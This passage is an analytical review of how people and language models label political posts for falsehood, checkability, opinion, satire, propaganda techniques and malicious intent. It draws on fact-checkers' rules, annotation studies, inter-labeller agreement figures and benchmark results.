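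GPT-5.4 mini's misleadingness scores for PolitiFact claims allow a rough estimate of how many true statements mislead. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* used a prompt that listed missing context and misread jokes, as well as factual errors, as signs of misinformation. On a scale from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), claims rated "true" or "mostly true" averaged 0.727, and those rated "false" or "mostly false" averaged 0.914. With a cutoff of 0.5, a claim with the average score for the "true" or "mostly true" group would be classified as misleading.

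At a stricter cut-off of 0.86, which the researchers set just below the typical range of scores for "mostly false" claims, the model's recall was 0.923 on false claims and 0.522 on true ones, so it still wrongly flagged 48% of the true claims. On the PolitiFact sample, 95% of its flags were correct because true claims were rare. It flagged about 1,807 false claims and 96 true ones.

The same error rates would do far more damage where most posts are accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts on a platform are misleading. The model would flag 92 of them, along with 430 of the other 900. Only 18% of its flags would be correct, and human moderators would spend most of their time clearing posts that were not misleading. The full-sized GPT-5.4, at a cut-off of 0.742, recognised 66% of the true claims. At that rate, false alarms would fall to about 309, but only 23% of flags would be correct.

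The real false-alarm rate is probably lower. Fact-checkers pick true claims that sound doubtful, whereas most posts contain little that would lead a model to flag them. The researchers also scored about 2.5 million posts on X that had received no Community Note (a user-written correction), and their average score was 0.467. Some of the false alarms may not be errors, since two-thirds of the "true" group were rated only "mostly true". However, the researchers chose both cut-offs using the same claims they used to report these results, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

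The check also left out claims rated "half true", many of which are accurate but misleading. The model ran without web search. Given only the words "Murders rose 50 per cent under this mayor", it cannot tell whether murders went from two to three in a town or from 200 to 300 in a city.

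## Opinion, prediction and satire

A model with a search tool could find out how many people were murdered under the mayor, but no search would settle whether the government has "sold out the country" (C), because two people could agree on everything the government has done and still disagree about that. Anyone who labels political posts meets many such statements and has to decide how to handle them before sorting the rest into true and false.

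### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if evidence could show it to be true or false, so even a false claim can be checkable. "The Earth is flat" is checkable, unlike "Chocolate ice cream is the best dessert". Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) use both examples in their instructions for a language model in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*. They also labelled 4,987 sentences from Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

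How confident a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether it can be checked. One Knesset speaker said that Israel had 700,000 pensioners, which official records could confirm or refute. Another sounded at least as certain in saying that equal transport fares were "without a doubt" an important issue, but no record could show whether that is true.

Many political statements are hard to classify. "This budget will put 50,000 people out of work" is a prediction, and nobody can refute it on the day it is made. A fact-checker can still find out whether it comes from a published forecast and quotes the number correctly. Two years later, employment figures will offer a partial test. The label therefore depends on when someone labels the statement, and a labeller with hindsight may mark a forecast as false even though it was reasonable at the time.

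Causal claims about policy look more like ordinary facts. Goldin and colleagues treat them as a separate type of claim, alongside claims about quantities and laws in force. But "the mayor's policing plan cut burglaries" means there would have been more burglaries without the plan, and nobody can observe that. The Journal, an Irish news site, declines to fact-check predictions and counterfactual claims (claims about what would have happened otherwise). Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every claim about what a policy achieved. Journalists could still partly check the burglary claim by finding out whether burglaries fell and whether they fell as much in towns without such a plan.

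The truth of some claims depends on what a contested word means. A 1948 United Nations convention defines "genocide" as requiring an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. "The army is committing genocide" is therefore checkable in principle, and courts do rule on such accusations, though evidence of intent is hard to get and a case can take years. The person who posted it may also have meant only that the army is killing a great many civilians. "Socialist" has no legal definition. It is false of many politicians whose opponents call them socialists if it means somebody who wants the state to own industry, but true of a good number of them if it means somebody who wants a larger welfare state.

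The American fact-checking site Check Your Fact avoids claims with ambiguous wording, according to its *Our Methodology*. A dataset builder can instead define an ambiguous term in the labeling rules. This makes the labels consistent, but they depend on a meaning the speaker may not have intended. The problem grows when a dataset covers several countries. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, cites fieldwork in Senegal among Wolof speakers, whose word *demokaraasi* has more to do with collective security and solidarity than with choosing between candidates.

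### An opinion with a fact inside it

"The government has sold out the country" (C) is an evaluation, but it takes for granted that the government did something. Linguists call this a presupposition. A reader who replies "No, it was a good deal" disputes the evaluation but accepts that there was a deal. Replying "What deal?" disputes the presupposition, and evidence can settle that dispute.

Suppose the post appears under a rumour that ministers have secretly sold the country's ports to a foreign state. If the sale took place, the post is an opinion about it; otherwise, the post passes on a falsehood without stating it. A classifier given only the post cannot distinguish the two cases.

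Fact-checkers can go further because they ask what the speaker is referring to. According to *How we fact check*, Full Fact's staff look at the assumption underlying a claim as well as the evidence for it.

Meta sets the rating categories that independent fact-checkers use for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024), an opinion based on false information counts as "Partly False". Meta's example is a post that argues for a policy change using several claims, one of them provably false. Post C is harder to rate because it does not state the false claim. It may fit "Missing Context" better, since that rating covers content that implies a false claim. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, Meta shows "Partly False" posts to fewer people but generally only adds a label to "Missing Context" posts. A fact-checker who saw only an opinion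 in post C would not rate it.

### Exemptions for opinion

PolitiFact's journalists ask whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable". They do not check opinions and allow politicians some exaggeration. A student fellow at RJI, an American journalism institute, interviewed fact-checkers at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Washington Post* around the 2018 midterm elections and found that their common rules excluded both opinions and predictions.

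These rules can be hard to apply. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, said in *8 tips for fact checking from PolitiFact* that it is sometimes hard to tell a fact from an opinion, because opinions can rest on incorrect facts. Full Fact (2025) describes finding that what seemed to be a factual claim was really an opinion. According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, Full Fact's staff monitor more than 300,000 English sentences a day, and since May 2025 an AI system has ranked claims for them. The system favours specific, measurable claims that affect many people, and takes into account whether a claim is a personal experience or a prediction.

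Meta exempts opinions and politicians' statements from fact-checkers' ratings, so post C would be exempt on both grounds if an opposition leader wrote it. Fact-checkers could rate the same words from an ordinary user if the opinion rested on a false fact.

Whether these rules apply now depends on the country. Meta decided in January 2025 to replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, so anyone who trains a model on Meta's ratings will have little American material from after 2025. Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) describes the independent fact-checkers as continuing elsewhere. A year after the decision, the company had no concrete plans to end the programme in Poland or other European markets, according to XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*. By September 2026 it was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement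 for professional fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's oversight board wants the company to keep both.

### Satire without its source

Satire is usually exempt too, as long as people can recognise it. Meta's *Content fact-checkers prioritize* (2025) notes that fact-checkers typically leave clearly satirical or humorous content alone. The daylight-tax story (D) would be exempt on the humour site's own page.

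The cropped screenshot contains the same story, word for word, but falls into a different category. Meta has a "Satire" rating for irony, exaggeration or absurdity that a reasonable user would not immediately recognise as satire, including satire without clear labelling. Meta does not restrict a post with this rating, but it attaches the fact-checker's article. If the user adds the caption "They are really doing this", the story is still unchanged, but the user is no longer joking. The post then fits "False", a rating for claims with no basis in fact, and Meta dramatically reduces the reach of posts with that rating.

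The screenshot's label would also depend on the dataset. Snopes has a satire category but PolitiFact does not, so a PolitiFact journalist who checked it would probably have to rate it "false" or "pants on fire".

Zaghouani argues that language models tend to mistake satire and irony for literal endorsement, particularly when the conventions of the political culture are unfamiliar. A model that receives only the text of the daylight-tax story can look for absurdity, but real policies are sometimes strange; Britain taxed windows until 1851. Adding the publisher's name to the training data would help the model avoid flagging known humour sites, but the crop removes that name.

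### How well people separate fact from opinion

Telling opinions from factual statements is difficult for people, too. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults to sort five factual statements and five opinions by type, whether or not they thought the factual ones were accurate. Only 26% sorted all the factual statements correctly, and 35% sorted all the opinions correctly.

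Many of the mistakes followed party lines. For example, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans correctly classed as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States. Democrats were more likely than Republicans, by 37% to 17%, to wrongly class as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage was essential to the health of the American economy. *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) also found that respondents with stronger hostility to the other party were more likely to see their own side as having facts and the other side as having opinions.

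Trained labellers with written guidelines do better than chance, but their agreement is modest. Since 2023 the organisers of CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, have run a task in which programs sort sentences from news articles into subjective and objective. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*, report on more than 14,000 sentences in nine languages. The table gives agreement between labellers and the best team's macro-F1 for eight of them:

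| Language | Agreement between labellers | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.55 (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.85 |
| Romanian | 0.30 (Cohen's kappa) | 0.81 |
| Italian | 0.53 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.81 |
| English | 0.43 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.81 |
| Polish | One labeller | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 0.54 (Cohen's kappa) | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | One labeller | 0.64 |
| Greek | 0.36 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.51 |

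The programs did almost as well on Romanian as on any other language, although the labellers agreed least there. The organisers probably dropped the sentences the labellers disagreed on, which left the easy ones in the test set. Two people labelled 300 Romanian sentences, but the test set contains 206. If the missing 94 are the disputed ones, raw agreement was 69% and kappa comes out at about 0.29, almost exactly the reported figure.

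The same three people labelled the German test sentences in 2024 and 2025, but agreement between them (kappa) fell from 0.70 to 0.55. The choice of articles probably accounts for much of the fall. After labelling, they discussed every disputed sentence until they agreed.

The labelled sentences also show that "subjective" and "uncheckable" are different things. A Bulgarian sentence saying that somebody felt stupid on learning the facts is labelled "objective", though only that person could know whether it is true. Two Ukrainian examples report politicians' opinions. One, labelled "objective", quotes Donald Trump as saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration. The other, labelled "subjective", reports a vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is not coping with a task. The single labeller may have treated a direct quotation as a fact about what somebody said. That is defensible,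 but an "objective" label then does not mean that the quoted opinion can be checked.

### Worth checking, or merely checkable

Fact-checkers don't have time to check most verifiable claims, so many researchers train models to predict check-worthiness instead of checkability. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) defines a check-worthy statement as one that makes a verifiable claim that could affect or interest the public. Applying this definition requires judging a claim's importance as well as separating fact from opinion.

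Criteria for check-worthiness can conflict with rules that exclude opinion. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset, treats check-worthiness as a matter of degree in principle but uses two categories in practice. Its rules count a claim as check-worthy if it meets any one of four criteria, such as being controversial or coming from an influential public figure, but generally exclude purely subjective statements. If an opposition leader said that the government had sold out the country, the statement would meet the criteria for both the check-worthy and non-check-worthy categories.

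Goldin and colleagues had three linguists label 100 Knesset sentences independently. The linguists disagreed about which claims 35 of the sentences contained. On the other 65, all three gave the same check-worthiness label 57% of the time, and kappa was 0.58. Agreement would probably have been lower with the 35 sentences included.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, since superseded, did badly on the 56 simplest sentences. Without explanations, they matched the majority label 30% and 38% of the time, close to a random choice among three categories. Adding definitions of the categories raised GPT-4 only to 32%, but adding four examples of each raised it to 61%. This suggests that the labellers distinguished the categories in a way that the written definitions did not capture. Small Hebrew models trained on the labelled sentences reached 77% to 79%. The best had a kappa of 0.63 with the labels, as high as any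 linguist's agreement with the other two, so a higher score might mean only that the model had learned one labeller's habits.

Newer models can still fail to recognise uncheckable statements. Kula and Tamajka (2026), in *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats*, tested several on 329 Bulgarian tweets, 199 of which made no verifiable claim:

| System | Verifiable claims recognised | Other tweets recognised | Accuracy |
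|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 51% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 39% | 95% | 0.73 |
| Four open-weight models that debate | 76% | 82% | 0.80 |

GPT-5.2 and the Llama model have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled about 98 tweets as checkable, while the Llama model missed most of the real claims. In the third system, one model moderates a debate among three others until they agree or reach 20 rounds. This system had a macro-F1 of 0.79 on 318 English texts labelled for check-worthiness, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o mini alone.

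### Delete, separate or force

Dataset builders can delete uncheckable items, give them their own category, or label them true or false anyway.

Opinions have often been removed from the data before a detector's builder starts work. As Sahitaj and colleagues point out, PolitiFact's staff have already left opinions and personal experiences out of their archive. A detector trained on that archive will still be given opinions once a platform uses it. Its probabilities for "true" and "false" must add up to 1, so it cannot answer "neither". It will label post C according to which training claims the wording resembles. If angry language was more common among the false claims, it will probably answer "false".

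The test score does not reflect the damage, because the test set contains no opinions either. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 posts are uncheckable and that 60 of the other 600 are false. A detector flags 48 of the false posts and 27 true ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. If it also flags one in ten of the uncheckable posts, it adds 40 wrong flags, and the share that are correct falls to 42%.

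The usual remedy is to filter out opinions before fact-checking. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a process in which objective sentences go straight to fact-checking and subjective ones need further work first. But a filter as permissive as GPT-5.2 was on the Bulgarian tweets would let through about half of the uncheckable posts in this example, and only about half of the detector's flags would then be correct.

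A separate category, such as the "unverifiable" label in the four-country study of social media posts, lets a model avoid classifying a claim as true or false. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a tool that assesses subjectivity separately from truth. It highlights subjective sentences in an article and shows their share on a gauge, and users draw their own conclusions. Its subjectivity classifier had an F1 of 0.78 in English.

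An "unverifiable" category creates a new boundary that people can exploit. "I think poll workers printed 40,000 ballots overnight" is as checkable as the original forged-ballots post (A), but a model that associates "I think" with the category may let it pass. The category also mixes insults and predictions with factual claims for which nobody has found evidence yet, and some of those claims will turn out to be false.

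A separate category for unverifiable posts also changes published estimates of misinformation. If 100 posts are misinformation, 500 are credible and 400 are unverifiable, misinformation makes up 10% of the total. Deleting the unverifiable posts would raise that share to 17%.

Forcing opinions into a category with factual claims is harmless in some tasks. *MultiCW* groups opinions with trivial claims, which makes sense for a filter because the label means only that fact-checkers need not look at them. But a detector that sorts posts into true and false would learn to label insults as true if its training data put opinions under "true", and to treat strong opinions as disinformation if the data put them under "false". Labellers who made the partisan mistakes that Pew recorded could put their own side's opinions under "true" and the other side's under "false", and the model would learn their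 partisan bias.

The builder can also label the parts of a post like C separately. Goldin and colleagues allow several claims per sentence, each with its own label, and count the sentence as worth checking if any of its claims is. The evaluation in post C would then get no verdict, while the supposed sale of the ports could be checked. Labellers would first have to agree that the post refers to a sale, and Goldin's linguists disagreed on this kind of question for 35 of their 100 sentences.

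## Manipulation and intent

Nobody can rate "The government has sold out the country" (C) true or false, but a labeller can record that "sold out" is emotive, or that the author seems to want readers to turn against the government. These labels record manipulation instead of falsehood. Technique labels identify rhetorical devices, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear, and purpose labels identify what the author is trying to achieve, such as shifting blame or confusing people. Both can apply to accurate statements and to opinions.

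### A list of techniques

Most technique labels go back to a collection of English news articles that Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, published with a list of 18 techniques. They gave their labellers a definition of each one, usually with an example. Six of them are:

| Technique | What the labeller looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
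| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" |
| Doubt | Questioning somebody's credibility | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Winning support by making people afraid of the alternative | "stop those refugees; they are terrorists" |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as the only ones | "There is no alternative to war" |
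| Whataboutism | Accusing an opponent of hypocrisy without answering the argument | "What about ...?" |
| Slogans | A brief and striking phrase | "Make America great again!" |

The list includes only techniques that a labeller can judge from the article itself. Da San Martino and colleagues left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that suit one side, because the labeller would need to know the missing facts. The murder post (B) is a clear case of card stacking, so the list has no obvious label for it. The list also misses the forged-ballots post (A), because its author states a made-up claim in neutral words. Post C, an ordinary insult, fits the list best of the five test posts.

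Longer lists can close some of these gaps. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) labels 20 techniques in 1,266 Indian news articles. Smears and "assertion", a category for fact-like statements, account for 36% of the 3,922 marked passages. Either category might cover the forged-ballots post, but "assertion" could also cover much normal political speech.

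### How far labellers agree on techniques

Da San Martino and colleagues first considered paying members of the public to label the articles. In trials, people were unlikely to call a clearly propagandistic text propaganda if they shared its views. The researchers instead hired professional annotators, who spent 395 hours on 451 articles. Two annotators worked through each article independently, marking every passage that used a propaganda technique and naming the technique. They then discussed all their marks with a third person and agreed on a final version.

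The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a score for tasks in which labellers have to find passages as well as label them. Like kappa, gamma corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.24 for one pair of labellers and 0.28 for the other. When the researchers compared only the passages and ignored the names of the techniques, the scores rose only to 0.30 and 0.34, so the labellers mainly had trouble noticing techniques rather than telling them apart. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages that only one labeller had marked. These are roughly four-fifths of the 7,485 passages in the final version, so one person working alone would have missed many of them.

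Later projects have changed the list of techniques, the language and the way of measuring agreement. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition for propaganda detectors, used an enlarged version of the same collection and cut the list to 14 techniques. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) labels 23 techniques in Arabic and English texts. *BanglaRhet* (2026) covers political speeches in Bangla, with one set of labels for rhetorical devices and another for kinds of persuasion. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three people chose the most important technique in each of 355 English tweets that other labellers had already identified as Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine.

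| Source | Labels | What the score compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | 18 | Two people working alone | Gamma 0.24 and 0.28 |
| The same | 18 | Each person and the final version | Gamma 0.39 to 0.74 |
| *SemEval-2020 Task 11* | 14 | Each person and the final version | Gamma 0.6 on average |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | 23 | Each person and the final version | Gamma 0.546 (Arabic), 0.535 (English) |
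| Sahitaj and colleagues | 14 | Three people working alone | Alpha 0.12 |
| The same | 14 | Three people who saw an AI model's suggestions | Alpha 0.59 |
| Afroz and colleagues | 20 | Pairs of people, on 20 articles | F1 for overlapping passages, 0.63 |
| *BanglaRhet* | 9 and 7 | Labellers before discussion, on 500 segments | Kappa 0.67 and 0.71 |

Labellers' scores against a final version look better than their scores against each other, partly because each labeller helped to write the final version. The gamma of about 0.54 in 2026 was measured against a final version, so the comparable figure for 2019 is 0.60, the four labellers' average against the final version, rather than the 0.24 and 0.28 between labellers. Seven years of revised guidelines have not obviously made trained people more consistent at finding techniques, although a list of 23 techniques is harder to apply than one of 18.

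The Bangla scores are higher for at least two reasons. The labellers gave each segment a single dominant label from a short list, so they did not have to search for passages. They also practised until their disagreements had settled down. Single labels do not guarantee agreement, however. The three people who labelled the tweets also chose one label per tweet, but all three chose the same one for only 7.6% of the tweets. Many of the tweets used several techniques at once, so the labellers had to rank the techniques as well as recognise them.

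Sahitaj and colleagues then repeated the exercise with help from Llama 3.3. The model marked passages in each tweet and suggested a technique for each. The labellers saw these suggestions but not the model's label for the whole tweet. Alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. Some of the rise in alpha probably comes from the three labellers following the same suggestions. Among tweets with at least three marked passages, the model's label for the first passage matched its hidden label 77% of the time, so the suggestions came close to revealing the hidden label. The kappa between the labellers' majority choice and the hidden label was 0.84.

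People agree much better on whether a whole article is propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), three experts judged 200 articles written by a language model, and their alpha on this yes-or-no question was 0.83. Agreement on particular techniques was lower, and only moderate for doubt and exaggeration. The researchers had told the model to write some propaganda and some ordinary articles, so the two kinds were probably easier to tell apart than in real news.

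### Honest politicians use the same techniques

The main objection to technique labels is that honest politicians use the techniques too. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels 25 techniques in parliamentary debates from Bulgaria and Poland, on subjects such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Half of the Bulgarian sentences and 46% of the Polish ones contained at least one. In Russian posts on Telegram, a messaging platform, the share was 59%. The subjects were contentious and no doubt some of the speakers were dishonest, but a detector that relied on the presence of techniques would have trouble distinguishing parliamentary debates from Telegram posts.

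Some uses of the techniques are also justified. "Massacre" is a loaded word, but it is sometimes accurate. A health ministry may save lives by appealing to fear when it warns people about an epidemic.

Despite this, some datasets turn technique labels into a verdict on the whole text. Kmainasi and colleagues count a text as propagandistic if it contains even one technique. By this rule, 64% of their Arabic texts and 28% of their English ones are propagandistic, and post C would be too. They asked several recent models to apply the yes-or-no label:

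| System | Macro-F1, Arabic | Macro-F1, English |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Small Qwen model trained on the labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The small 7-billion-parameter model beat far more capable ones, probably because it had learned how little it takes for a text to count as propagandistic in this dataset. GPT-5 and Gemini may have applied the label only to something more serious than a single loaded phrase.

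Identifying individual techniques is even harder for models. Piskorski and colleagues trained a language model for each of three languages to name the techniques in a sentence, and macro-F1 was 0.24 for Bulgarian, 0.23 for Polish and 0.07 for Russian. The models did fairly well on techniques with recognisable vocabulary, such as name-calling in Bulgarian (0.68) and loaded language in Polish (0.59), but scored zero on several others, including false equivalence. Human labellers also struggled with false equivalence, because they had to understand the issue well enough to see why a comparison that sounds balanced is wrong. To spot a straw man, they had to remember what the opponent had said earlier in the debate.

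The usual reply to the objection is that purpose separates propaganda from ordinary rhetoric. Sahitaj and colleagues use a standard definition of propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people think and do to serve the propagandist's aims. Under this definition, someone who raises a fear because it is justified would differ from someone who raises it to turn neighbours against one another, even if both use the same words.

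Defining disinformation as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people think and do, in order to serve the source's aims, would also cover election campaigns. To exclude them, the definition would have to require an illegitimate purpose, but people disagree about which purposes are illegitimate and whether disinformation requires intent at all. Even if they agreed, a labeller would still have to infer the purpose from the text.

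### Purpose labels on tweets about Ukraine

Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, compared purpose labels with technique labels. Five people described in their own words the intent behind 300 English tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. GPT-4 grouped the descriptions, and the team refined the groups in discussion. They ended up with 17 narrow labels under five broad purposes:

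- Distort reality and rewrite the past, for example with fake quotations or Soviet nostalgia.
- Shift blame and justify aggression, for example by presenting the attacker as the victim.
- Delegitimise the opponent, for example by calling all Ukrainian soldiers Nazis.
- Manufacture consent and identity, for example with "us against them" appeals.
- Confuse and distract, for example by spreading rumours.

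Several of the narrow labels, such as "whataboutism", describe techniques, so the scheme classifies purpose mainly through its broad labels. Even the broad label "delegitimise the opponent" describes what most opposition parties try to do to a government. Post C would fit that label whether a hostile state or a disappointed voter had written it.

Stähelin and colleagues started with a scheme of 17 propaganda techniques based on the work of Sahitaj and colleagues. They sorted these into five broad groups, such as "emotional and loaded persuasion", largely by which techniques tended to occur in the same tweets. Both schemes also have a category for tweets that are not propaganda.

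On the main narrow label for each propaganda tweet, kappa was 0.309 for the purpose scheme and 0.594 for the technique scheme. Stähelin and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of labelling intent, since several purposes were often plausible at once. But 0.594 matches, to three decimal places, the alpha Sahitaj and colleagues obtained from people who had seen an AI model's suggestions. Without suggestions, alpha was 0.12. If the people who applied the purpose labels had no such help, as seems to be the case, the fairer comparison is about 0.31 for purposes against 0.12 for techniques. The labellers and tweets were different, so this does not show that purposes are easier to label, but it removes the evidence that they are harder.

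When labellers disagree, the ground truth can be a label that most of them did not choose. One Twitter user sarcastically asked whether it was acceptable for Nazis to kill Russians because they were not killing Jews. Of seven labellers, three chose "delegitimise the opponent", two chose "distort reality" and two chose "shift blame". "Delegitimise the opponent" became the correct label because it was the most common answer.

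The researchers used 500 tweets for each scheme, 210 for training, 90 for choosing settings and 200 for the test. Half of each set was propaganda. They tested four small models from 2024 and 2025, with and without training on the labelled tweets. One prompt asked for the broad category directly, and a two-step prompt asked for the narrow label first. The table shows weighted F1, which averages the categories in proportion to their size, so that the non-propaganda tweets count for half of the score:

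| Scheme | Training | Prompt | GPT-4.1 nano | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Direct | 0.379 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| Purpose | None | Two-step | 0.225 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Purpose | 210 tweets | Direct | 0.477 | 0.562 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Purpose | 210 tweets | Two-step | 0.571 | 0.554 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Technique | None | Direct | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.554 | 0.519 |
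| Technique | None | Two-step | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.373 |
| Technique | 210 tweets | Direct | 0.574 | 0.511 | 0.612 | 0.597 |
| Technique | 210 tweets | Two-step | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.657 | 0.661 |

The table does not support Stähelin and colleagues' claim that scores were consistently higher on the technique scheme, which they link to that scheme's higher agreement. The technique scheme scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but both schemes average 0.50, and the best score on the purpose scheme (0.685) is higher than the best on the technique scheme (0.661). Their claim has more support on macro-F1, where the technique scheme did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though the best scores were again close, at 0.560 and 0.539.

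Even that difference could come from the tweets themselves. Both schemes were tested on the same 100 non-propaganda tweets but on different sets of 100 propaganda tweets, and one set may have been easier. With only 200 tweets in the test, a score near 0.67 could also be six or seven points higher or lower by chance, which is well over the gap between the two best scores.

Comparisons within one scheme are sounder because the test tweets stay the same. Training raised the weighted F1 of every model, with both prompts and on both schemes, though in one case by less than a point. Before training, the models tended to flag any tweet that mentioned the war and used words such as "Nazi" or "genocide", even if the writer was reporting the news. After training, they made fewer such mistakes, and most of their remaining errors on the purpose scheme confused neighbouring purposes, such as rewriting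 the past and shifting blame. The models therefore learned something about the labels even though agreement between people was low. To find out whether purposes are harder to learn than techniques, somebody would have to label the same tweets under both schemes, with the same help for both or with none.

### Malicious intent in MALINT

MALINT's fact-checkers attached purpose labels to whole news articles, and only after deciding whether the article was disinformation. Modzelewski and colleagues define malicious intent as the broader goal of an author, which guides the particular stories that the author uses to reach it. They distinguish five goals, and an article can have several:

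| Goal | Articles | Best F1 of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining the credibility of public institutions | 321 | 0.70 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 234 | 0.65 |
| Promoting social stereotypes and antagonisms | 222 | 0.61 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.50 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.74 |

Before discussion, two labellers agreed on the goals of 65.19% of the articles and on the credibility of 85.31%. This gap is not entirely due to purpose being harder to identify, because labellers could choose any combination of five goals but only one of three credibility labels, which left more room to disagree about goals. After the supervisors' further pass, agreement between them was above 95%.

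The fact-checkers assigned no goals to credible articles, because Modzelewski and colleagues hold that credible content is inherently free of malicious intent. Nearly all of the 584 disinformation articles received at least one goal. The labels can therefore show what kind of disinformation an article is, but we cannot use them to test whether purpose separates disinformation from honest politics, because the labelling rules never allowed a credible article to have a goal. A factual article by somebody who wants to break up NATO counts as having no malicious intent in this dataset. If the fact-checkers had seen the bribery story (E) on a news site, they would have labelled it credible and given it no goal.

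Without that earlier judgement, some of the goals would describe most politicians. "Changing political views" means strengthening one side of a dispute and stirring up resentment against the others, which much campaigning does. Models also recognised this goal least well. The best F1 was 0.50, from Llama 3.3, compared with 0.38 for a simple program that only counted words. Models did best on anti-scientific views, probably because vocabulary about vaccines and hidden cures makes the goal easy to identify. Small models that assigned all five goals at once reached a weighted F1 of 0.82, higher than any model's score on a single goal, so scores on the two tasks are hard to compare.

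Modzelewski and colleagues also tested whether thinking about intent helps a model detect disinformation. They borrowed the idea from inoculation theory in psychology, according to which people resist persuasion better if somebody warns them about it and gives them counter-arguments. The method has two steps:

1. The model reads an article and says, with reasons, which of the five goals it serves.
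2. The model receives the article again with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and decides whether it is disinformation.

The five models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on MALINT with a plain instruction, and between 0.82 and 0.87 with the two-step method. Across MALINT, four other English datasets and three prompt wordings, the two-step method raised average F1 from 0.72 to 0.78. The gain was larger on long articles than on social media posts, and it averaged 20% on texts in six other languages.

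Some of these gains may come from careful reading rather than insight into intent. One of the three prompts already asked the models to reason in detail about the article, and with that prompt the highest score on MALINT was 0.887, from GPT-4o mini without the intent analysis. Adding the analysis lowered that score to 0.877 but raised the other four models' scores. The list of goals also suited the six-language texts unusually well, because they came from an archive of pro-Kremlin disinformation, which typically attacks Western alliances and institutions.

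The method also tends to make the model flag more texts as disinformation, which helps on test sets where 21% to 55% of the texts are disinformation. On a live platform, a model that looks for signs of "undermining public institutions" will find them in reports on real scandals.

### Sparing legitimate criticism

Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, tried to prevent such false alarms through the wording of the prompt. They collected 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram from before Germany's February 2025 federal election, most of them by searching for the names of politicians and parties. They wanted to find manipulative storylines, whether or not their facts were true.

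The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, to classify each post and give a reason. They told it to act as an analyst of foreign information manipulation and to look for attempts to "collapse uncertainty" into a malicious plot. A post also had to match a motif from at least one documented campaign, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia are ruining the domestic economy. To avoid flagging legitimate critics, they instructed the model to answer "false" for "normal government criticism, policy skepticism, and personal economic frustration".

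A second program grouped the posts that the model had flagged, and a larger model summarised each group, producing 41 storylines. The largest, with 15,379 posts, was that the government was deliberately endangering German children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes. The summaries are weak evidence that the groups were manipulative, because the researchers asked the larger model to name the enemy and the "manipulative angle" in each group.

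To audit the filter, the researchers drew 100 posts that it had flagged and 100 that it had passed. One person labelled them without seeing the model's answers. This person set aside highly ambiguous posts as "borderline", and the researchers replaced them. Of the 100 flagged posts, 66 were manipulative, as were 6 of the 100 passed posts, which gives a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.77.

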